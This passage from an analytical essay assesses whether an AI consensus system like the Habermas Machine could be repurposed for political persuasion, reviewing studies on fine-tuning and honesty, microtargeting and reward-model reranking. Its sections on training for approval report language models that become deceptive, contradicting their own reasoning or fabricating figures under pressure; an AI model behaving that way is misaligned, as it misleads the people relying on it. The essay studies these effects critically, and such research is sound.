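- **Disinformation:** someone asks the model to write and spread misinformation.
- **Statistics:** the model is under pressure to invent or alter figures.

The table shows honesty scores out of 100 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The ordinary data were 10,000 examples from Alpaca, and the bad data were examples of harmful medical advice.

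| Training data | Provided facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.8 | 48.0 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary instructions | 62.8 | 42.4 | 29.2 |
| Ordinary instructions with 1% bad data | 50.4 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| Ordinary instructions with 5% bad data | 44.2 | 28.0 | 24.0 |
| Ordinary instructions with 30% bad data | 35.8 | 28.8 | 21.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model more honest about facts in its prompt and much less honest about statistics. The drop in the statistics score is probably real, because two Qwen models' scores also fell, from 50 to between 9 and 15 and from 54 to between 15 and 20, after training on correct code, mathematics or medical advice. The original models may often have refused to make up figures, and fine-tuning may have removed those refusals, but the scores alone can't show this.

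*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of ordinary training. Its researchers fine-tuned Qwen models on data meant to make them honest and, as a control, on Alpaca, which was not designed for that purpose. The models trained on Alpaca also scored high on honesty, and the researchers suggest that standard chat data might encourage honesty too. That fits the rise in the table's first column but not the fall in the third, so the effect of fine-tuning seems to depend on which kind of honesty researchers measure.

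Small amounts of bad data had a more consistent effect. Adding 1% harmful medical advice removed most of Llama's gain on provided facts and cut one Qwen model's score on the same measure by a quarter compared with the original. The training data was unrelated to the situations in the test. A campaign that fine-tuned a model on old leaflets, some of them misleading, might unintentionally make it less honest in general.

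The scores call for some caution because Hu and colleagues report one figure for each model and dataset with no margin of error, and the findings of Fraser and colleagues suggest that small differences between single runs mean little. Some of the disinformation scores are also hard to believe. For example, the larger Qwen model's score rose from 28 to a perfect 100 after training on severely wrong medical advice. The model may have stopped writing text that the judge could count as a lie.

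The fine-tuned models kept their general abilities. Llama scored 77.4 on a test of school mathematics after ordinary training and 78.5 when the researchers added 20% bad data. This supports the second premise, because the model became less honest without losing its skills. An operator who tested only a model's capabilities would therefore not notice that it had become less honest.

### Training on an audience's approval

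A consensus model learns from people's approval, so research on training for approval is more relevant here than research on medical advice. Hu and colleagues simulated conversations between an AI therapist and its users, who were played by a second language model. Some users were biased, meaning they wanted support for a harmful plan such as binge drinking. The researchers then fine-tuned the therapist on the conversations that users rated highest.

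The researchers measured deception by counting how often a model's final answer contradicted its own correct reasoning. The rate was 26.9% for the original model and 27.9% after training with no biased users, so approval from ordinary users had almost no effect. It was 30.5% when a tenth of the users were biased, 28.8% when a fifth were, and 36.5% when all of them were. The researchers emphasise the result for one-tenth, but the test had only about 180 examples, so the increase over the original model amounts to about six answers and could be due to chance.

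#### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models for tasks much closer to a campaign's. They had two open-weight models, a Qwen and a Llama with 8 billion weights each, write sales pitches from real product descriptions, election statements from biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Each task used 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

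GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters with short biographies, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The characters compared two messages about the same product, candidate or event, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the message that most of them preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments. The first method resembles the way Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned their drafting model, but it uses an audience's choices instead of quality ratings. A training run took one to two hours on a single processor, so cost would not stop a campaign from using either method.

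The researchers had GPT-4o check the messages for several problems. The table gives the share of messages with each problem, and the relative change from the untrained model in brackets.

| Problem and model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| Misrepresentation in sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
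| Disinformation in elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| Disinformation in elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Disinformation on social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| Disinformation on social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

The relative changes look more alarming than the absolute ones. The 57% increase in misrepresentation is a rise from about nine to about 15 of 1,024 pitches, which could easily be chance. Training also brought Qwen almost no benefit here, since the audience preferred the trained model's pitches in only 50.08% of comparisons. The increase in Qwen's social media posts with disinformation, from about 17 to about 49, is much stronger evidence of a real change.

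Training Llama for popularity, by contrast, reduced disinformation from about 80 posts to 57, so by this measure its posts became more faithful to the article. The audience also preferred the trained model's posts 52.4% of the time.

El and Zou counted a message as disinformation if it included any figure that was missing from the source. One article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model's post put the number at 80. A correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere would also count, but a false claim with no number in it would not. The researchers did not ask the models what they believed, so the results show how faithfully the messages followed their sources, not how often the models lied. People checked only 20 messages for each type of problem, which is too few to show how many false alarms to expect when the true rate is one or two in a hundred.

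The results changed when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience of characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections again increased on average, by 18% and 19% in relative terms, but disinformation in elections did not change on average. After training on choices and comments, Llama's election statements won 57.1% of comparisons, while the share with disinformation rose only from about 4.9% to 5.0%. The model evidently won votes from this audience without inventing many figures.

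#### Real readers and instructions to be truthful

To test one of the trained models on people, the researchers showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% it received from the simulated audience. The reported significance is somewhat overstated because it treats all 925 choices as independent, even though the same people judged many products.

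This is fairly good evidence that approval from simulated shoppers carries over to real ones. It does not cover election statements or social media posts, where readers may know more about the subject. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could recognise fabricated claims and rate them lower, which might reduce the problem if a model learned from that feedback.

All the models had instructions to be truthful, which meant staying true to the product description in the sales prompt and to the biography or the facts in the other two. Training still increased misrepresentation and disinformation in most cases. The instructions may have kept the rates lower, but the experiment had no version without them for comparison. No more than 8% of messages had either problem in any condition.

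Researchers faced more restrictions when they used a hosted model. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's election task for fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini but accepted their sales and social media tasks. Fraser and colleagues received a warning about political campaigning while running their safety test on the same model, probably because ten of the test's requests asked for political promotion.

### Accuracy in the persuasion experiments

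Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best evidence on accuracy in political persuasion, because their models argued with real people. They used a language model with web search to rate 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated well with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample (0.84). Of the claims, 81% were more accurate than not.

Instructing the models to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy on average, but it made their claims less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The models may have kept producing claims after running out of well-established facts.

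The table shows how other changes affected persuasion and accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking by predicted belief change, open-weight models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training to imitate successful conversations, open-weight models | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
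| An instruction to fabricate, instead of one to use facts, Llama 405B | −0.73 (could be chance) | −2.51 |

Only the second and third rows involve a change to the weights of the model that writes the replies. Reranking did not change those weights but still reduced accuracy slightly, because the reward model predicted how much replies would change beliefs and took no account of whether they were true. Imitation training did change the weights, and the models became more accurate. In this study, the researchers' own fine-tuning for persuasion therefore made the model neither less truthful nor reliably more persuasive.

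The loss of accuracy is much larger in the newer GPT-4o. It is unclear whether the same training caused both this loss and the gain in persuasion. Even without doing any retraining of its own, a campaign that switched to that version would have lost more accuracy than one that added reranking to an open-weight model.

These figures measure accuracy, not honesty, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not separately ask the models what they believed. The distinction matters little to voters who hear the claim.

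### Whether a persuader needs false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that false claims made the models more persuasive. If they had, a campaign would have a reason to remove an honesty constraint. Telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information made it no more persuasive than telling it to use facts. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims had no positive link with persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They take this as some evidence that inaccuracy was a by-product of making more claims and not a cause of persuasion.

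The fabrication test was weak, however. The instruction reduced the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so participants heard almost the same mixture of truth and error as they would have without it. The test therefore can't show what would happen if a model built its whole case on an invented scandal.

The number of accurate claims is another reason to doubt that campaigns need falsehoods. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made at least 15 accurate claims per conversation (62% of more than 25). With the other strategies, it made fewer than eight (78% of fewer than ten). The instruction roughly doubled the number of accurate claims but lowered the percentage of claims that were accurate. A campaign could in principle check the replies, delete the errors and still have more accurate claims than with the other strategies. The study did not test whether the replies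 would still be more persuasive with the errors removed.

Accurate messages can change minds. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, GPT-4.1 moved people away from economic misconceptions, which it could do by giving them correct information. The campaign for lower speed limits could also rely on accurate information if the evidence on road deaths supported it.

A campaign that relies on a false figure needs the model to state it, but may not have to retrain the model. Ren and colleagues found that most of the leading models they tested in early 2025 lied when a prompt put pressure on them, even in short, simple scenarios. They concluded that the usual training to follow instructions was not enough to prevent this. Newer models may resist such pressure better, which would make fine-tuning more important to such a campaign.

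None of these experiments retrained a consensus model. The evidence does support part of the second premise for a consensus model built on a commercial assistant, which has been trained to be somewhat honest. Fine-tuning can weaken that honesty cheaply, sometimes by accident, and without reducing the model's other abilities. But honesty would not have stopped most campaigns, because a model can argue for one side using only accurate claims.

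## How much tailoring a message to its audience adds

The argument's third premise, that a repurposed consensus model would persuade people more effectively than existing tools, depends partly on tailoring. The model might tailor each message to its reader, but that helps a campaign only if a tailored message persuades better than one written for everybody.

### What to compare a tailored message with

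Researchers have compared tailored messages with no message, with a generic message and with the best single message. Comparing a tailored message with no message measures its whole effect, much of which an untailored message might also have had. Comparing it with a generic message is fairer, but if the generic message is weak, the tailored one may have a larger effect just because its argument is better. To decide whether tailoring is worthwhile, a campaign needs to compare it with the best single message, the one that would have the largest average effect if everyone received it.

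Suppose the campaign for lower speed limits addresses equal numbers of parents and commuters. Message A is about children's safety, and message B is about smoother traffic. The table shows how many points each choice moves each group. The figures are invented.

| Situation | Messages sent | Parents | Commuters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group has a different best message | A to everyone | 5 | 1 | 3 |
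| | B to everyone | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| | A to parents, B to commuters | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Both groups have the same best message | A to everyone | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| | B to everyone | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| | A to parents, B to commuters | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |

When the groups have different best messages, targeting raises the average from 3 to 4.5. When A is best for both, perfect targeting means sending A to everyone, so it adds nothing. Yet a study that compared perfect targeting with a randomly chosen message would report a gain of 1 point, because A and B average 3.5, and that gain would come from picking the better message rather than from matching messages to people.

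Parents respond more than commuters even when A is best for both. For targeting to help, it isn't enough that some people are easier to persuade. Different people must also have different best messages. If p_g is group g's share of the audience and e(m, g) is the effect of message m on that group, the gain from targeting is:

Gain = Σ_g p_g × max_m e(m, g) − max_m Σ_g p_g × e(m, g)

In the first term, each group gets its own best message, and in the second, everyone gets the best shared one. The gain can't be negative if the campaign knows the effects and who belongs to which group, but real campaigns have to estimate both. Where the groups have different best messages, a campaign that sorted people correctly 75% of the time would average 3.75 points instead of 4.5. Sorting by coin toss would average 3, the same as no targeting.

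### Choosing among tested adverts

*Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, compared tailored messages with the best single message. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, the researchers began with online experiments on more than 23,000 people in 2022. Some participants watched one of many video adverts about either a US citizenship bill or a universal basic income, while a control group received only basic information about the policy. The researchers then trained a model on the results to predict which advert would work best for which kind of person.

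They then divided more than 5,000 new participants into four groups. One group saw the advert that had done best overall, another saw an advert picked at random, a third saw adverts that the model had matched to each person using one to four characteristics, and the fourth was again a control. Because the participants were new, the matched adverts could not look good merely by fitting chance patterns in the first set of results.

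Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, gives the number of messages as 26 and reports that the matched adverts had about 70% more effect than the best single advert and 200% more than an arbitrary one. If the best single advert had an effect of 1, the matched adverts had an effect of 1.7 and the arbitrary one about 0.57. A campaign using an arbitrary advert could therefore have increased its effect by about three-quarters just by testing its adverts and sending everyone the best one.

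Matching messages to one audience characteristic, such as party, worked as well as matching them to several. This is evidence that targeting works, but not that detailed personal data makes it much more powerful. The gain from matching varied substantially between the two policies. In a further experiment with adverts that covered several issues, the matched adverts did no better than the best single advert.

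*Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities*, a study of light bulb purchases, finds that more data helped targeting. It estimates how energy-intensive people's chosen bulbs would be under different messages. With twenty facts about each person, targeting gave an average of 1.84, against 1.88 for the best uniform message, which was about energy independence. With ten facts, the figures were 1.86 and 1.87. The differences are small, but a change of 0.01 can correspond to more than 0.5% less energy use.

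Comparisons with a random advert are harder to interpret. In *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021), participants watched one of five adverts against Joe Biden during the 2020 US election. Jacobs-Harukawa trained a targeting model on the responses of people who saw randomly allocated adverts. Targeting had no average effect on partisans but an effect of 8.7 points among unaligned people who had not yet voted. Some of that effect could have come from showing more people a generally effective advert, as in the speed-limit example where A is best for everyone.

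Researchers writing on the LSE Impact Blog (2025) concluded that campaigns can shift public attitudes with broad appeals that suit the majority, without emphasising different aspects to different people. They based this on a conjoint study of climate policy, a survey that varies several features of a proposal at once.

### Having a model write for one person

A language model can write a new message for each reader instead of choosing from a set of existing adverts. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 and 8,587 US adults. Participants reported ten facts about themselves, including age, religion, occupation and party. Most then read a message of about 200 words on one of four issues, while a control group read none.

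In the tailored condition, GPT-4 received one, three, five, seven or nine of the reader's personal details, with instructions not to mention them. In the generic condition, it had the same persuasive task but no personal information. In a third condition, it received details that were wrong for the reader, to test whether any advantage came from the match. The table shows each condition's effect relative to the control group, in percentage points.

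| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Tailored to wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The tailored messages did slightly worse on average than the generic ones, though the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.226). The effect of tailoring, calculated from that P value, ranges from about −3.6 to +0.9 points, so a large benefit is unlikely, but the experiment doesn't prove that tailoring is harmful. Using more personal details did not reliably help either. Each one added an estimated 0.13 points (P = 0.20), and no single detail was more useful than the others.

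The generic text that Hackenburg and Margetts call the "best message" was a single GPT-4 draft that had not been chosen through testing. A campaign that tried many drafts might have found a stronger generic message, which would make tailoring look worse.

This result and the 70% gain found by Tappin and colleagues are compatible. The matched adverts came from a model trained on people's measured responses, while GPT-4 had to infer from someone's age or religion what would persuade them. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that its inferences may have been poor, or that it may have reduced varied groups to a single typical view and so produced messages that readers found stereotyped. They also suggest that the strongest case for these policies may not depend on who is reading.

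Argyle and colleagues also found no evidence that microtargeted messages from an AI were more persuasive than one generic message. The AI treatments that worked moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, so even if tailoring had increased the effect by a quarter, it would have added at most 1 point. A gain that small is hard to detect without a very large sample.

### Giving the model a person's own reasons

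Demographic facts are a poor substitute for knowing what someone thinks. In their 2025 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly varied whether the system received participants' initial ratings and written reasons, and tried three ways of using this information:

- **Prompting.** The model's instructions included the participant's rating and written reasons.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained models on conversations, about half of which came with the rating, the reasons and nine other details. These were age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and the importance of the issue to the person.
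- **Choosing replies.** A personalised reward model used the same information to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's belief.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than 1 point in any study. The effect is probably real but small, less than a fifth of the gain from telling models to use facts and evidence.

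The comparison may understate how much it helps to know the other person's views, because even a model with no advance information could read people's objections during the conversation and respond to them. The 0.43 points measure only the benefit of knowing those views before the conversation starts. Advance information might matter more for a leaflet, which can't adapt to its reader, but Hackenburg and Margetts gave their model only demographic and political facts for that format, not written reasons.

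### The cost of getting the reader wrong

With such a small gain, a campaign can't afford many mistakes. In the 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, messages based on the wrong details had about half the effect of generic ones (3.12 points against 6.20, P = 0.016). Suppose a correctly tailored message gains 0.43 points over a generic one and a wrongly tailored message loses 3.08. If p is the share of people whose details the campaign has right, it breaks even when:

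0.43 × p = 3.08 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 0.88

The campaign would have to be right about nearly nine people in ten just to match a generic message. This estimate is rough, because the gain was measured in conversations and the loss in short texts that got every detail wrong, and most real mistakes would be smaller.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar pattern in charitable donations. In both of its studies, appeals written for the wrong kind of person raised less than generic appeals. Correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one study. The paper suggests this is because writers in that study addressed their own demographic group, whereas writers in the other had to address several.

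A message can also reach people it wasn't meant for. Druckman describes research by Hersh and Schaffner in which appeals to groups such as Latinos or born-again Christians barely persuaded members of those groups but put off others who saw them. In another study, Spanish-language adverts raised support for candidates among bilingual people and lowered it among people who spoke only English. Druckman points out that the adverts Tappin and colleagues matched to readers carried less of this risk, because they did not have to mention the reader's identity.

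### Why some studies report larger benefits

Some of the most cited results in favour of tailoring don't measure changes of opinion. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon et al., 2024) used generative AI to fit political adverts to people's personalities and found a consistent but small advantage across four studies. Participants rated how persuasive an advert seemed on a five-point scale. The researchers then simulated 100,000 responses, using 3 as the cutoff for being persuaded, and estimated that a perfectly matched advert would persuade 2,490 more people than one with a typical mismatch.

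That figure counts people whose rating of an advert crosses the middle of the scale, not votes. A rating could move from just below 3 to just above it without any change in the person's view of the policy. The comparison also leaves out the best single advert, which might have scored well with people of most personalities.

Matz and colleagues (2024) likewise used ChatGPT to match messages to psychological profiles. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as covering consumer marketing, political appeals and health. The personalised messages did better than non-personalised ones on perceived persuasiveness and on outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate. Willingness to pay is closer to a campaign's goal than a persuasiveness rating is, but the comparison was still with a generic message.

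A higher rating for a message does not necessarily mean a larger effect. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, people who read a correctly tailored message were 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the generic one to say it would best persuade someone somewhat like themselves, but the tailored messages did not change opinions more than the generic one did. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes studies of charity conversations in which changes to an AI's emotional language and personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect their donations.

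*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study by Salvi and colleagues (2025) in *Nature Human Behaviour* as showing that personalisation raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2% "compared to a persuader operating without personalization data". That increase would turn a 50% chance into one of about 64%. But both *Sensed but Not Told* and *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) say the study compared a personalised AI with human debaters. If so, the figure doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring, because it also includes any advantage the AI had over people without personal information.

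*Successive Training Stages* also can't show how much personalisation contributes, because it uses the same personalisation in every AI condition and gives neutral texts only to the control group. This design suits its purpose, which is to compare models at different stages of training. *Annie, Are You Okay?* mentions a result in which personalised conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, but that figure measures the effect of the whole conversation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation either.

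The kind of data used for tailoring may also explain some of the disagreement. Simchon and colleagues and Matz and colleagues matched messages to psychological traits, while Hackenburg and Margetts used the kind of facts found in voter databases. Personality might be a better guide to what persuades someone, but the studies also differ in the outcomes they measured and the messages they used for comparison, so we can't tell from them whether it is. Tappin and colleagues included moral values among the characteristics they used and still found no gain from using more than one.

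Studies also differ in whether they make the tailoring noticeable. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to hide it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment in which an assistant openly refers to the user's background, because earlier studies had trouble making personalisation noticeable. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found in three studies that personality-matched political adverts kept their advantage over non-targeted ones even when pop-ups warned people about the targeting.

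There is also less evidence on AI than one would expect from the number of papers. Only one study reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) explicitly personalised its messages. This makes the two largest experiments described here, by Tappin and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues, especially important. Both found that a campaign can gain something from matching messages to people, but the size of the gain differed. The two results are not exactly comparable, because Tappin and colleagues chose between adverts with different arguments, while the conversational AI used by Hackenburg and colleagues could already adjust its arguments as it went along.

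### What a consensus model would add

A consensus model would give a persuader residents' opinions in their own words, which are more informative than demographic facts. If a commuter writes that lower speed limits would make the morning queue worse, the campaign knows which objection to answer. Another commuter of the same age and party might write something quite different.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave their systems this kind of information and still found only a small benefit. Their method of choosing replies is very similar to a repurposed consensus model, so the result is strong evidence against the third premise, at least where it relies on tailoring.

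In the persuasion experiments, personalisation moved people by only 0.43% of the scale, whereas leaving out a person's opinion in the 2022 exclusion test lowered their agreement by about 8% of that test's scale. The tasks and comparisons differ, but the gap suggests that a person's written opinion is a much better guide to what they will endorse than to what will change their mind.

A better system might use the same information to tailor messages more effectively. The reward model in the persuasion experiments could not choose between strategies, so it had little chance to send a safety argument to one person and a traffic argument to another. Researchers could test this by giving people short messages with clearly different arguments, training a model to predict each person's change of opinion from their written reasons, and comparing the messages it selects with the best single message.

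If a reward model predicted persuasion accurately, a consensus model could also use it to choose the best single message, the draft with the highest average predicted change. This might help a campaign that had never tested its adverts more than tailoring would. But the campaign could find its best message without a consensus model by testing several drafts on a sample of voters.

### Long acquaintance

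Most experiments on tailoring cover only one message or conversation. An agent that interviews the same resident for every consultation could learn much more, including which arguments they accepted before. *MERIT* (2026) proposes a memory system for persuasion over several years. For each persona, the system records past conversations, current trust and receptiveness, which strategies worked and how the persona negotiates. Personas are convenient for developing such a system, but they are weak evidence of how residents would respond to it.

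Akbulut and colleagues had 992 participants discuss relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the AI remembered earlier conversations, another received a summary of a detailed survey the participant had completed, and a third had no personal information. Repeated contact affected how competent, useful and close the AI seemed to participants more than personalisation did.

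Personalisation somewhat changed how people sought advice and shared information. If it led residents to disclose more, a persuader could later have better data, even if the first conversations were no more persuasive. The study did not test this, because its AI gave advice rather than trying to win support for a political position.

The researchers also designed the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations. If opinions had a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be 6 points, about 14 times the average gain from personalisation in the 2025 persuasion experiments, so a study of this size could miss a benefit that built up slowly. Nobody has shown whether months of contact would make an AI better at persuading a particular person or just make the person more used to it.

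### Choosing whom to contact

A campaign can also use data to choose whom to contact. Druckman does not count this as targeting, because his definition requires a match between the message and the recipient. In the speed-limit example where A is the best message for both groups, tailoring adds nothing. But if the campaign can afford to reach only half the residents, contacting parents gives 5 points per person, while contacting residents at random gives 4.5. When the groups have different best messages and the campaign has only message A, contacting parents gives 5 points and contacting residents at random gives 3.

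Differences in how strongly people respond are enough to make targeting worthwhile, even if the same message works best for everyone. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* describes a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but affected particular groups. Campaigners who knew in advance which groups would respond could have concentrated their money on them.

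Finding persuadable voters usually takes an experiment. Kalla and Broockman, two political scientists, describe work with campaigns that randomly assigned which voters received letters or visits, to learn who could be persuaded. In one state, using an experiment to choose whom to approach produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations. This effect is measured in votes from real campaigning, so it isn't directly comparable with survey effects measured in points of support, but it suggests that choosing the audience can matter more than adjusting the wording.

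Residents' written opinions might help with this choice. *Personalized to Persuade* cites research in which personalisation worked on weak and moderate opinions but not on those that people held strongly and personally. A model could perhaps tell from what residents write which kind of opinion they hold. No one has tested whether it could do this better than a short survey question about how sure they are, and it would work only for residents who had taken part in the consultation.

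## What a persuader would gain from a consensus model, and which safeguards would hinder it

Suppose two campaigns for lower speed limits have the same budget and target the same residents. Both can use a current commercial chatbot, and one also has a consensus model. The argument's third premise is true only if the consensus model helps that campaign persuade noticeably more people than the other does.

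### What a general model already offers

A campaign with only a chatbot starts from a strong position. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, commercial AI models working from a prompt outperformed champion debaters. Among participants who at first opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The paper also cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

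A general-purpose model can also process the opinions from a large consultation. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues noted that Gemini 1.5 could fit a thousand opinions into its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. A campaign that obtained residents' opinions could paste them into a chatbot and ask for a message that answers the most common objections.

A consensus model would mainly give a persuader a trained reward model and a supply of people's written opinions. The 2025 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give a rough idea of how much each might help. Commercial models had an average effect of 9.8 points without reranking. Reranking by predicted belief change added 0.63 points, and giving a system personal information added 0.43. If the two gains are additive, a consensus model would increase a campaign's effect by about 1.1 points, or 11%.

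The sum is rough, partly because one of the personalisation methods used the reward model, so the two gains may overlap. It is also a generous estimate for a consensus model, because the reward model in those experiments had learned from changes of belief, while a consensus model's has learned from agreement. However, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even small effects can matter at scale.

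Reranking helped open-weight models more, but it only brought them to 9.6 points, about level with commercial models without a reward model. A campaign that can use a commercial chatbot would take longer to get a similar result by building a reward model for a weaker one.

### The small model that outperformed Gemini

One result does favour the campaign with the consensus model. The Habermas Machine's small reward model predicted people's preferences better than Gemini 1.5 Pro did. The researchers reported this comparison in the supplement to their 2024 paper, and *Habermas Machine*, an online explainer, also describes it.

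The researchers gave Gemini a question and one participant's opinion, then used it to rank the candidate group statements in two ways. In one, they showed Gemini all the candidates and asked for a ranking. In the other, they ranked the statements by the average probability Gemini assigned to their words. Both methods did better than chance but significantly worse than the small reward model, both for individual rankings and for the result of an election that combined them.

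Tessler and colleagues (2026) mainly attribute this to the reward model's training on human preferences for this particular task. If they are right, a campaign can't get the same judgement just by paying for a bigger model. It needs people's ratings, which whoever runs a consensus model has.

The comparison has several weaknesses as evidence about persuasion. The main one is that it measured which statement a person would prefer, not which would change their mind. The reward model also had an advantage, because it had learned from the same kind of statements, written for the same kind of participants, as those in the test. Ranking statements by the probability of their words is an odd way to use Gemini, since people won't necessarily agree with a probable statement. The explainer makes a similar criticism. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also now an old model, and a current one might close the gap.

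A later experiment suggests that the selection procedure helps little without a good predictor. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) ran a version of the Habermas Machine on Gemma 2, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights. It scored the statements by "egalitarian perplexity", a measure based on how improbable a text is according to a language model, with lower scores being better. Effective selection should improve the score when there are more drafts to choose from, but the score was 15.54 with one draft, 17.38 with ten and 15.55 with 50. A second model, used as a check, gave scores of 12.20, 11.73 and 12.82.

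A simpler method, which also generates several drafts and keeps the best, scored higher at every number of drafts. Language models assigned these scores, so the results can't show which statements a group of people would have endorsed. But they suggest that someone who copied the published procedure onto a downloaded model would not automatically get a system as good as the original.

### What the public data would save

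A persuader doesn't have to take a reward model from anyone, because the data needed to train one are public. Tessler and colleagues released the questions and the human feedback that they used to train and evaluate the Habermas Machine. A third party's guide, *Habermas Machine Dataset*, lists four files:

- participants' comparisons of candidate statements;
- their final preference rankings;
- their ratings of position statements;
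- their answers to the survey after each round.

Other researchers already use the data for new purposes. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) pooled the machine's statements on each topic across groups to study how ambiguous they were. A campaign with some technical skill could use the comparisons to train its own agreement predictor. That predictor would have learned from UK adults discussing UK questions, so it might do badly elsewhere. Tessler and colleagues also warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English.

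Bakker and colleagues report a total cost of about £46,000 for their 2022 study and an average rate of £15 an hour, figures that help to put a value on the data. The 3,211 participants each spent 45 minutes to an hour in a session, so their pay alone would come to between £36,000 and £48,000. The total therefore seems to leave out most of the researchers' salaries and the computing, and a campaign starting from nothing would pay more.

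The training data for the Habermas Machine came from 2,473 people in sessions of about an hour. At the same rate, collecting it again would cost about £37,000, which is roughly what the public files would save a campaign. But those files contain mostly ratings of agreement. To train their reward model on changes of belief, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations. Conversations in their study lasted nine minutes on average, so at £15 an hour the participants' time would cost:

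56,283 × (9 / 60) × £15 ≈ £127,000

Questionnaires and using the language model would add to this cost. A national party could afford the total, but a residents' group probably could not. Both campaigns in the comparison would pay nearly the same, because the consensus model doesn't come with the most important labels.

An agreement predictor might still reduce the number of belief-change ratings a persuader needs if it had already learned something useful about how people react to political text. Researchers could test this by training two versions of a small model on the same ratings, one starting from an agreement predictor and the other from an ordinary language model. If the first needed far fewer ratings to predict belief change equally well, the third premise would be stronger.

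### Who would gain most

The value of a consensus model depends on what the persuader can reach.

**An outsider with downloaded weights** gains the least. Tessler and colleagues' data availability statement lists questions and human feedback but not the weights of their trained models, so the outsider would have to rebuild the system on an open-weight model. The outsider would control every part of it, but an open-weight model gives the same control without the consensus procedure. The outsider also doesn't have the residents' opinions, and the residents have no reason to read the outsider's messages.

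A customer of a hosted service can write prompts and use a separate reward model to choose among drafts, but the developer can limit fine-tuning, monitor requests or close the account. A campaign using such a service also lacks the residents' opinions unless it collects or buys them.

The operator of a consultation has access to the participants, knows their opinions and controls the system. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments wrote an average of 65 words in private, usually stating a position and the reasons for it. The researchers call this caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each person separately before making a proposal. People may tell such a mediator things they would not tell a campaign.

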